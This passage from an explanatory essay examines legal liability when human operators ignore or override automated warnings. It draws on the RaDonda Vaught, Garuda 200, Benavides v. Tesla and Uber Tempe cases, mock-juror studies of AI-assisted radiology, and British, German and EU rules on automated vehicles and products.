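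The employer's instructions can affect the second and fourth steps. Suppose the hospital had told doctors to click past allergy warnings during a software upgrade because pharmacists would check every order. A doctor who followed that instruction might not have breached her duty, and if she had, the hospital's share of the fault would be larger. But the instruction wouldn't protect her if she had read the note and knew that no pharmacist was working.

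### From negligence to recklessness

An ignored warning can also lead to a criminal charge, where the difference between what someone knew and what they should have known matters much more. Giannini and Kwik explain this distinction in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (2023) using the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have used for their criminal laws. Under the Code, a reckless person and a negligent person both create a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The reckless person is aware of the risk and disregards it, while the negligent person is not aware of it.

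A doctor who realizes that the patient may well be allergic but confirms the order because she is running late is reckless, while one who dismisses the warning unread is at most negligent. The log entry may be the same in both cases, so a prosecutor needs other evidence of what the doctor was thinking, such as a message to a colleague or the reason she typed for overriding the warning.

When software requires a reason for each override, a doctor who types "Allergy noted, benefit outweighs risk" therefore creates evidence of recklessness by recording that she was aware of the danger. A colleague who types "n/a" leaves less such evidence, even though he may have given the patient less thought. The careful doctor's best protection is that her note also records a justification, because the Code applies only to unjustifiable risks.

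Most legal systems in continental Europe have no separate category for recklessness. According to Giannini and Kwik, they divide conscious risk-taking between intent and negligence. Someone who accepts that the harm may happen acts with a form of intent called *dolus eventualis*, while someone who sees the risk but unreasonably trusts that the harm won't happen is consciously negligent. A doctor who read the allergy note and assumed that the patient would be fine could therefore be reckless in an American state but only negligent in much of Europe.

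Giannini and Kwik also ask how specific the person's foresight has to be. A driver always knows that driving carries some risk, and a user who has read "This system can make mistakes" knows little more than that. The allergy note identifies the patient, the drug and the injury, so a court can infer much more from it about what the doctor foresaw than it could from a general disclaimer.

### The presumption that people heed warnings

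The patient might also sue the company that made the software. In American product law, a seller that gives a warning may reasonably assume that people will read and heed it. This presumption comes from comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under comment j, a product that is safe when people follow the warning is not defective. The Restatement isn't a statute, and as of December 2026 state courts differ in how far they follow it.

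The presumption that users heed warnings can help either side. If the warning was adequate, the maker can argue that it was entitled to expect users to obey it. If the warning was missing or inadequate, courts in some states presume that the user would have heeded a proper one, so the injured person doesn't have to prove it. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted the second rule in 1993 in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.*, an asbestos case. The maker can rebut the presumption with evidence that the user would have ignored any warning.

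The presumption that a warning would have been followed is factually wrong for many prescribing alerts, which doctors often override. The better justification is that, without the presumption, a worker who became ill from unlabelled asbestos would have to prove that he would have obeyed a label he never saw.

If the doctor's screen had shown only "Possible reaction; consult the full prescribing information", the patient could argue that the wording was inadequate and that the doctor would have heeded a specific warning. If the doctor's log showed that she had dismissed 490 of her last 500 allergy alerts, the provider could argue that better wording wouldn't have changed her decision. The patient could reply that vague alerts had taught her to dismiss them. But American courts disagree on whether software counts as a product, so the case might depend on ordinary negligence rather than product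 liability.

### Dividing the fault

Suppose the court awards the patient 1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the doctor, 50% to the hospital and 30% to the provider. In England, the patient can generally collect the full amount from any of the three, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. In Tennessee, each defendant usually pays only its own share, so if the provider is bankrupt, the patient receives 700,000. Both rules should still be in force in December 2026.

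An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work as well as for its own. If the hospital employs the doctor, it may therefore have to pay her 20% share of the damages as well as its own share. In practice, when an operator is liable, the operator's employer or insurer often pays.

When the operator is the person injured, their share of the fault can reduce or bar their compensation, depending on the state. Suppose a driver ignores a warning, suffers a $1 million loss and sues the carmaker for negligence, and the jury finds the driver 60% at fault. In California, the driver would recover $400,000. In Florida, under a 2023 law, a driver who is more than 50% at fault generally recovers nothing. In North Carolina, almost any fault on the driver's part usually defeats such a claim. All three rules should still be in force in December 2026. When someone else is hurt, a jury can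 divide the blame between the driver and the carmaker, as a Florida jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025.

Criminal courts don't divide fault by percentage, so a jury can't find a nurse 20% guilty of homicide and her hospital 50% guilty. If the prosecutor charges only the nurse, the hospital's failings affect the verdict only if they create doubt about her guilt.

### RaDonda Vaught's override

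On 25 March 2022, a jury in Nashville, Tennessee, convicted the former nurse RaDonda Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Her patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, had died at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in December 2017 after Vaught gave her the wrong drug.

A doctor had ordered Versed, a sedative, because Murphey was claustrophobic and needed a scan. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* describes how Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic drug-dispensing cabinet. The cabinet didn't offer Versed because it listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught used an override that gave her access to many more drugs and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

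She then overlooked several other signs that she had the wrong drug. The vial's cap was marked "Warning: Paralyzing Agent", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death* reports from court records. The drug was a powder that she had to mix with liquid, which midazolam doesn't require. After injecting it, she left Murphey alone.

The prosecutors called the override reckless, but there was considerable evidence that nurses at the hospital used overrides routinely. Vaught told the state nursing board that they did so every day and couldn't get even a bag of fluids without one. Ethan Gulley, another former Vanderbilt nurse, testified for the prosecution at her trial that all the hospital's nurses were having delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that the practice was widespread. *Criminalization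 of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), a critique by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, reports that various nurses had used overrides to obtain almost two dozen medications for Murphey in the days before her death.

Nurses use the override daily, so using it is weak evidence that this nurse knew she was endangering a patient. The warning on the vial was stronger evidence for the prosecution because it named the danger and she could have read it in seconds. But ISMP reports that staff at other hospitals had also missed or misunderstood the warnings on such vials, and that some had taken vecuronium from a cabinet after typing the same two letters to find Versed.

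The prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, which requires consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. ISMP objects that they proved only that she disregarded policies and her training, not that she recognised the risk to Murphey. The jury may have partly agreed, because it convicted her of negligent homicide instead. This lesser offence doesn't require awareness of the risk, but in Tennessee the failure to notice it must be a gross deviation from ordinary care.

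The jury heard relatively little about the hospital. Ramona Smith, an agent of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, testified that she had examined only Vaught's error. She also read out her summary of a 2019 meeting, in which she had written that the state health department believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". Neither the department nor the prosecutors penalised the hospital. KFF Health News reports that Vanderbilt did not tell regulators about the error, although the law required it to, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. The hospital fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death publicly.

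The nursing board at first closed Vaught's case without action but later revoked her licence. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

After Murphey's death, hospitals and makers changed several conditions that had made the error possible. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to put the paralysis warning on the main label as well as on the cap. According to ISMP, at least one cabinet maker let hospitals require five letters instead of two for override searches from 2020. Even a third letter would have separated "VER" from "VEC". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the two largest makers, Omnicell and BD, have now updated their cabinets on ISMP's advice, and that many hospitals have extended barcode checks to everywhere patients receive drugs. These later measures show that the hospital and the makers could have prevented the error without relying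 on Vaught's attention, though they don't prove that she was careful.

In response to the case, Kentucky's legislature voted unanimously to give health workers immunity from criminal liability for mistakes at work, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The bill became law in 2024 and should still be in force as of December 2026. It might not have protected Vaught, because the Tennessee jury found a gross deviation from ordinary care.

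### The captain of Garuda flight 200

Vaught didn't properly read a vial with warnings printed on it, whereas Marwoto Komar, the captain of Garuda Indonesia flight 200, had warnings sounding in his cockpit. On 7 March 2007, he approached Yogyakarta too steeply and too fast in a Boeing 737-400 with 140 people on board. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and 21 people died.

The ground-proximity system gave 15 alerts and warnings during the approach, and the copilot called twice for the captain to abandon the landing. AeroSafety World (2008), summarising the official Indonesian investigation, reports that the captain was intent on landing and "either did not hear or did not heed the warnings". The difference matters in a criminal court, because he may have been negligent if he was concentrating on the runway and didn't hear the warnings, but he consciously took the risk if he heard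 them and carried on.

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-497 PK-GZC, Wednesday 7 March 2007* reports that the investigators also faulted the copilot and the airline, Garuda. Company instructions required the copilot to take control when he saw the captain repeatedly ignore the warnings, but he did not. Garuda had not trained its 737 crews in a simulator to respond to such warnings. The missing training would count against the airline in a civil case, but it does less to excuse the captain, because his copilot had twice told him what to do.

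In April 2009, the Sleman District Court found the captain guilty of negligence causing death and sentenced him to two years in prison (The Jakarta Post, 2009). The Yogyakarta High Court overturned the conviction that December because he had done his best to save the aircraft and its passengers, according to his lawyer in Australian Aviation's *Garuda pilot wins appeal against jail sentence* (2009). Reuters (2009) also got its news of the successful appeal from the lawyer. RNZ's *Garuda crash appeal lodged* (2010) reported in January that prosecutors had challenged the decision in Indonesia's Supreme Court, and that the captain blamed mechanical problems for the crash.

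The High Court didn't answer the main criticism of the pilot, that he should have abandoned the landing before the aircraft needed saving. Still, the two rulings differed on his guilt despite the 15 warnings.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Vaught and the captain seem to have missed or dismissed their warnings. A radiologist who considers an AI system's warning and disagrees with it is exercising human oversight as intended, but jurors may still hold the warning against her.

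Researchers at Brown University and other institutions tested this in 2025 with two fictional lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. One case had 652 participants and the other 682, all of them members of the public acting as jurors. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five conditions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether the participants learned its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

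| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI flagged the bleed, participants sided with the patient about 18 percentage points more often than when there was no AI. The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Telling participants this rate reminded them that a system can miss a bleed too. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

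The team's follow-up experiment, reported in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used only the brain-bleed case, and the AI always flagged the scan correctly. Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the second, she interpreted it without AI and then again with it. She found no bleeding in either version, and the patient suffered brain damage after receiving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse.

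Of the 142 participants who read about a single interpretation, 106 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had not met her duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about two. The difference is 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient after a single interpretation, but these figures give an increase of about 41%.

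Participants may have thought the first reading showed that the radiologist had formed her own opinion before rejecting the AI's, or they may have given her credit for looking twice. The study didn't investigate their reasons.

Both experiments measure the opinions of people who read a short description. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, follow a judge's instructions and discuss the case, and many malpractice claims settle before trial. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up can't predict real outcomes, and that a double reading may not reduce liability when the AI also misses the problem. The results can still help a hospital lawyer estimate how a jury might view a log that reads "AI: abnormal; radiologist: normal".

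### Obeying warnings that are wrong

If jurors punish people for disagreeing with a correct warning, an operator has a reason to obey warnings that she believes are wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists face pressure not to disagree with AI because it will count against them if they do so mistakenly. Patients then go through unnecessary scans, tests and worry.

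The earlier rule for when to warn shows how this defensive obedience works. If missing a bleed is 10 times as bad for patients as an unnecessary follow-up, a radiologist should order a follow-up whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If her fear of a lawsuit makes a miss feel 20 times as bad, she will order one at 1 in 21, or about 5%. Patients with a risk between 5% and 9% would then have follow-ups that do them more harm than good on average. For a stroke patient, the harm could be serious, because a false report of bleeding can delay or prevent treatment with t-PA.

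The experiments didn't observe radiologists at work, so they are evidence that the incentive exists, but not of how often radiologists give in to it. They also suggest that courts could weaken the incentive by hearing the AI's error rates, and hospitals could do so by recording the radiologist's opinion before she sees the AI's. But if she rushed her first reading just to have it on file, the record would protect her without helping the patient.

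### Transition demands in Great Britain

A radiologist can't know in advance how a jury will judge her disagreement with an automated system, but for self-driving cars the UK Parliament has tried to specify when responsibility passes to the person inside. The relevant rules are in sections 7 and 46 to 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). The official text, updated to 12 June 2026, marks these sections as not in force, and they probably still aren't as of December 2026.

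Later developments make an early start unlikely. The government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (July 2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a consultation on the draft was due to run until 9 September. Other parts of the regime have begun, including, on 15 May, most of the permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses.

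Section 46 creates the legal role of "user-in-charge". This is a person in an authorised self-driving vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while the self-driving feature is on. The feature must be able to drive safely without anyone monitoring it, so a driver who has to supervise the car, like the Tesla driver in Texas, wouldn't qualify.

Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the part of the Act that contains these sections, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from the way the vehicle is driven. The immunity ends once the car has issued a proper transition demand and the time allowed for taking over, called the transition period, has run out. Suppose a car issues a demand and allows ten seconds:

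| What happens | Position of the person in the car |
|---|---|
| After 6 seconds, the car runs a red light while the person is still putting down a book | Immune |
| The person takes over after 4 seconds and drives carefully, but can't avoid the result of something the car has already done | Immune |
| After 12 seconds, nobody has taken over, and the car stops in a traffic lane as its authorisation allows | Immunity lost |
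| After 12 seconds, nobody has taken over, and the car breaches its duty to deal safely with this and hits a cyclist | Immune under section 48(2) |

Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to set requirements that make a car's demand that someone take over perceptible to anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities. The period for responding must be long enough to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until it ends. The car must then give a further signal and deal safely with a person who still hasn't responded. If the offence results from a breach of that last requirement, the person remains immune even though he ignored the demand.

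Losing immunity doesn't make someone guilty. Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver, but doesn't attribute the car's behaviour to him if he didn't cause it. In the third row, a prosecutor would still have to prove that his conduct amounted to an offence. The Act also removes immunity in a few other situations, such as when he parks illegally and walks away, or tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

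Section 51 divides the burden of proof between the defendant and the prosecution. A defendant who claims immunity must prove that he was the user-in-charge and that the immunity had not ended. If he relies instead on the car's failure to deal safely with a missed demand, he only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. To prove that the immunity had not ended, he will often need the car's record of when it issued the demand. The Act allows the government to require companies to collect and share such data.

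A fixed deadline is fair only if it allows enough time to regain control. Before Parliament passed the Act, Giannini and Kwik recommended that researchers test transition demands on people to make sure they can do so. Section 7 doesn't require such a test or specify a number of seconds. Some research supports eight to ten seconds, which may be enough for someone reading a book but too little for someone who has fallen asleep.

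### Obvious circumstances in Germany

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act has applied since 2017 and should still be in force as of December 2026. It lets the driver of a highly or fully automated car turn away from the traffic, as long as he stays alert enough to take over. He must take over without delay when the system asks him to, or when he recognises, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

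If a tyre bursts and the car begins to shake violently, but the system gives no warning, a German driver who keeps reading has probably breached his duty. In Great Britain, once the Act's rules are in force, a user-in-charge who did the same would normally remain immune from driving offences, because the system had not issued a transition demand.

The German rule makes use of a driver who notices what the sensors have missed. Its weakness is that the driver is allowed to look away but is then judged by what should have been obvious. A violent shake is obvious even to a driver who is reading, but a faded lane marking may look obvious only to a court that has seen the crash video. The British rule is easier to follow, but it also protects someone who sees a danger and does nothing.

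In a civil claim, German law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but section 18 of the same Act lets him avoid liability by proving that he wasn't. Section 63a requires the car to store the time and place of each change of control and each request to take over. If there was no request, that record helps the driver show that he didn't ignore one, but he may still have to show that nothing else should have prompted him to act.

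## When responsibility stays with the maker or the organisation

A carmaker may be liable for relying on a warning even if the driver was at fault for ignoring it. To decide whether the maker is liable, a court asks how safe the product was for the people who would actually use it. The driver's conduct affects the court's decision but seldom determines it.

### Warnings and safer designs in American law

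Under the 1965 Restatement, a product was not defective if it was safe for people who followed its warning. The American Law Institute abandoned that position in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under the newer text, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so rather than issue a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. The institute reasons that some users never see a warning, while others are inattentive or have little motive to obey it. Engineers rank warnings below design for much the same reason.

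The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, although a prominent label on the tyre warned against this, and the tyre exploded. The court still upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, because a safer design for its inner edge was available. The decision should still be good law in Texas as of December 2026, but other states differ in how far they follow the newer Restatement.

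A maker doesn't have to prevent every misuse. In Florida, whose rules matter below, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. A plaintiff can also prove a defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Both tests should still apply as of December 2026. A maker's records matter under both tests because a company that has logged the same misuse many times can hardly call it unforeseeable.

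### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, takes a similar view of warnings. According to one recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the articles, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". A product is judged by the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The same recital treats a machine user's lack of concentration as an example of foreseeable misuse.

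Under Article 13, the maker's liability "may be reduced or disallowed" if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but a third party's fault doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person.

In the amoxicillin example, the patient is the injured person and the doctor is a third party. If a defect in the ordering software helped cause the injury, the provider would owe the patient full compensation even if the doctor had carelessly clicked past a warning. The provider could then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. But if a driver ignores his own car's warning and is hurt, a court could reduce his compensation, possibly to nothing.

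The directive explicitly covers software. The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult if only the provider understands the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the directive helps claimants by requiring disclosure of evidence and by allowing rebuttable presumptions, including one that applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with evidence in other civil claims, but the European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025.

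The Product Liability Directive has been in force since December 2024, but it applies to individual claims only through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, which has the same rule on third parties but no comparable passage on warnings. Most of the software and cars in use in the EU in December 2026 will therefore still fall under the older rules.

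### The crash on Card Sound Road

The most prominent American test of these principles in a partly automated car is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on a two-lane road that ended at a T-junction. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides agreed on before trial.

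McGee had switched on Autopilot, which combined steering assistance with cruise control. It limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road, but he drove at 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. The car continued to steer. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

If McGee had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. He ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking.

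| When | What the car recorded or displayed |
|---|---|
| Previous three months | 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut McGee out for inattention |
| Earlier on the same drive | One strikeout and five audible warnings |
| 66 seconds before impact | A dashboard notice that the cruise control would not brake |
| While he reached for the phone | The sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car neither sounded a collision alarm nor braked |
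| 1.65 seconds before impact | Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert without a reason |

After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Many strikeouts came less than ten minutes apart. Tesla's systems recorded this, but the company neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

Accounts of the final minute differ. One footnote in the order states that McGee received no alerts after the notice about braking, while another records an alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. Tesla (2025), in a motion filed after the trial, counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. Whichever account is correct, the alert at 1.65 seconds came too late to prevent the crash. At 62 mph, even a driver who braked firmly at once would have needed about 1.7 seconds' notice, and this alert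 did not warn of an obstacle.

The notice about braking is better evidence for Tesla because it was true, specific and more than a minute early. But at 62 mph a car covers over a mile in that time, so McGee could not have learned from the notice that the road was about to end.

### The plaintiffs' case and Tesla's reply

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had built a system that made drivers complacent and then relied on warnings it could see were failing. Tesla's manual described the steering function as only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee switch it on elsewhere. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better. One of the plaintiffs'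 experts, Alan Moore, proposed disabling the steering function for a week after three forced shutdowns.

Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee had his foot on the accelerator and, for at least the last 20 seconds, his hands on the wheel. He had stopped at the junction dozens of times, always by braking himself. He also admitted that watching the road was his job, with or without Autopilot.

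Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the collision. Emergency braking systems were then designed to avoid hitting the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, not the side of one parked off the road. The software that had detected the Tahoe ran in a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. If Tesla had made its cars brake for objects outside the lane, they would also have braked for hazards that didn't exist, which could have caused other crashes and taught drivers to ignore warnings. Over 70 models offered comparable assistance without restricting it to certain roads. Only a Cadillac had such a restriction, and it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made, and Tesla warned that punishing makers for features that a few people abuse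 would discourage features that protect everyone else.

Tesla has the better argument on emergency braking. Although the car detected a pedestrian, a detection that engineers don't yet trust may produce too many false alarms to act on. Tesla's argument is weaker on where drivers could use Autopilot, because the car already applied a lower speed limit on that road, so its software could distinguish the road from a highway. The argument is weakest on the strikeouts, because a longer lockout would have needed no new sensor and Tesla had 23 records showing that the short one wasn't changing this driver's behaviour.

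The plaintiffs struggled most to prove causation. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for a phone and crashed even without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. One expert, Mary Cummings, believed McGee had felt free to look down because he trusted the car to cope, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" or Tesla's on-screen message confused users. Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

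### Why the warnings didn't end the case

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case without a trial. In June 2025 she dismissed the claims of faulty manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury. She wrote that an injury can have several legal causes under Florida law, so McGee's admitted fault didn't rule out Tesla's.

Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn about a danger as obvious as driving without looking. The judge thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that a jury might not find that danger obvious. McGee had described the system as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

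She also distinguished instructions from warnings. The messages on the car's display told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but they didn't mention the risk of injury or death. The manual did, but he had never read it. In Florida, that would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings. The plaintiffs replied that the manual was hard to reach because Tesla supplied it only on the touchscreen, and the judge left the jury to decide whether McGee's failure to read it was partly Tesla's fault. Tesla later pointed out that he hadn't read the paper manuals for his other cars either.

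According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, an earlier jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, and *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. This matters for warnings because neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had seen Tesla's messages or agreed to supervise its car.

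### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is therefore punitive, and Florida allows such damages only on clear and convincing evidence of much worse conduct than an ordinary defect involves. McGee wasn't a defendant at the trial; the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

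If EU rules had applied, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and could then have pursued McGee for his share. But European awards are usually far smaller, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that evidence about its handling of the crash data and about Elon Musk's predictions had inflamed the jury. She refused in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla also maintains that the punitive damages cannot exceed three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $169 million. Its motion based this limit on a Florida statute, and Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also cited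 a pre-trial agreement.

The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support Tesla because they fear that the verdict will stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In the latest report, dated 9 November 2026, Tesla was again urging the court to throw out the award (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No ruling on the appeal had been reported by then, so the verdict is not yet final.

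### The Uber test car in Tempe

In an earlier crash, prosecutors charged only the operator. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

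The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing.

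The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. But the system didn't alert her during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking for whenever Uber's software was driving.

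The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to it and was looking at a work device. On either account, she wasn't watching the road, which was her main job for Uber.

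The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had assessed risks inadequately and had no effective way to counter operators' growing complacency. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's impairment by drugs, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of self-driving tests.

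In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators of automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker's reputation instead of the person. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light seemed to show that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open, and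 much of the blame went to the operators who had misread the situation.

The Tempe case fits Elish's description of how blame is distributed. Vasquez was the only one convicted, although she didn't choose the software or the one-second delay, or decide that she would work alone. The case fits less well with the idea that the operator had little control, because she could have watched the road and braked even though she couldn't correct the software's classifications. Long, uneventful monitoring is hard for anyone, but that explains losing concentration much better than it explains using a phone. She and Uber were both at fault, but the criminal process dealt only with her.

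McGee is a weaker example because he chose the speed, overrode the cruise control and took his eyes off the road, yet most of the money was to come from Tesla. Tesla would say that the jury blamed the company for a reckless driver's actions. Still, if the court had accepted that McGee was the sole cause, nobody would have examined why 23 strikeouts had so little effect.

The concept is therefore a useful reminder to check whether anyone else should be a defendant, but it doesn't determine how much blame an operator deserves. "Limited control" is a matter of degree, and Elish doesn't set a threshold. An operator who is convenient to blame may also have been careless.

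### Would excusing operators make them careless?

If operators can blame the system, they may take less care. McGee's behaviour seems to support this concern, since he suffered no lasting consequence for 23 strikeouts and kept driving in the same way. But holding a maker liable doesn't excuse the operator, and the Florida jury assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault. And excusing the maker whenever an operator is careless gives the maker less reason to improve its warnings.

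Some experiments suggest that accountability makes people more vigilant. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation errors than the others. In an earlier simulator study, telling professional pilots they were accountable made no difference, but pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more often. In both studies, accountability meant explaining oneself to an experimenter soon afterwards, which is very different from the remote possibility of a lawsuit.

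Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) compared patients in American military hospitals who could sue over poor care with active-duty patients who could not. Doctors spent about 5% less on inpatient care for those who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The study didn't measure attention to warnings, but it suggests that removing the threat of a lawsuit needn't make professionals careless.

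If the risk of dying doesn't keep a driver's eyes on the road at 62 mph, a possible court judgment years later probably won't either. Liability is more likely to change decisions that people make deliberately and in advance, such as how long a lockout lasts or how many people sit in a test car, and companies make most of those decisions.

### Measuring the operator's contribution

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer offer a way to estimate how much an operator contributes to decisions made with an automated system. Their *Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a set of possible actions with probabilities p, the entropy in bits is:

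H = −Σ p log₂ p

Let X be the operator's action and Y the system's output. In its simplest form, the operator's share of causal responsibility is:

Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

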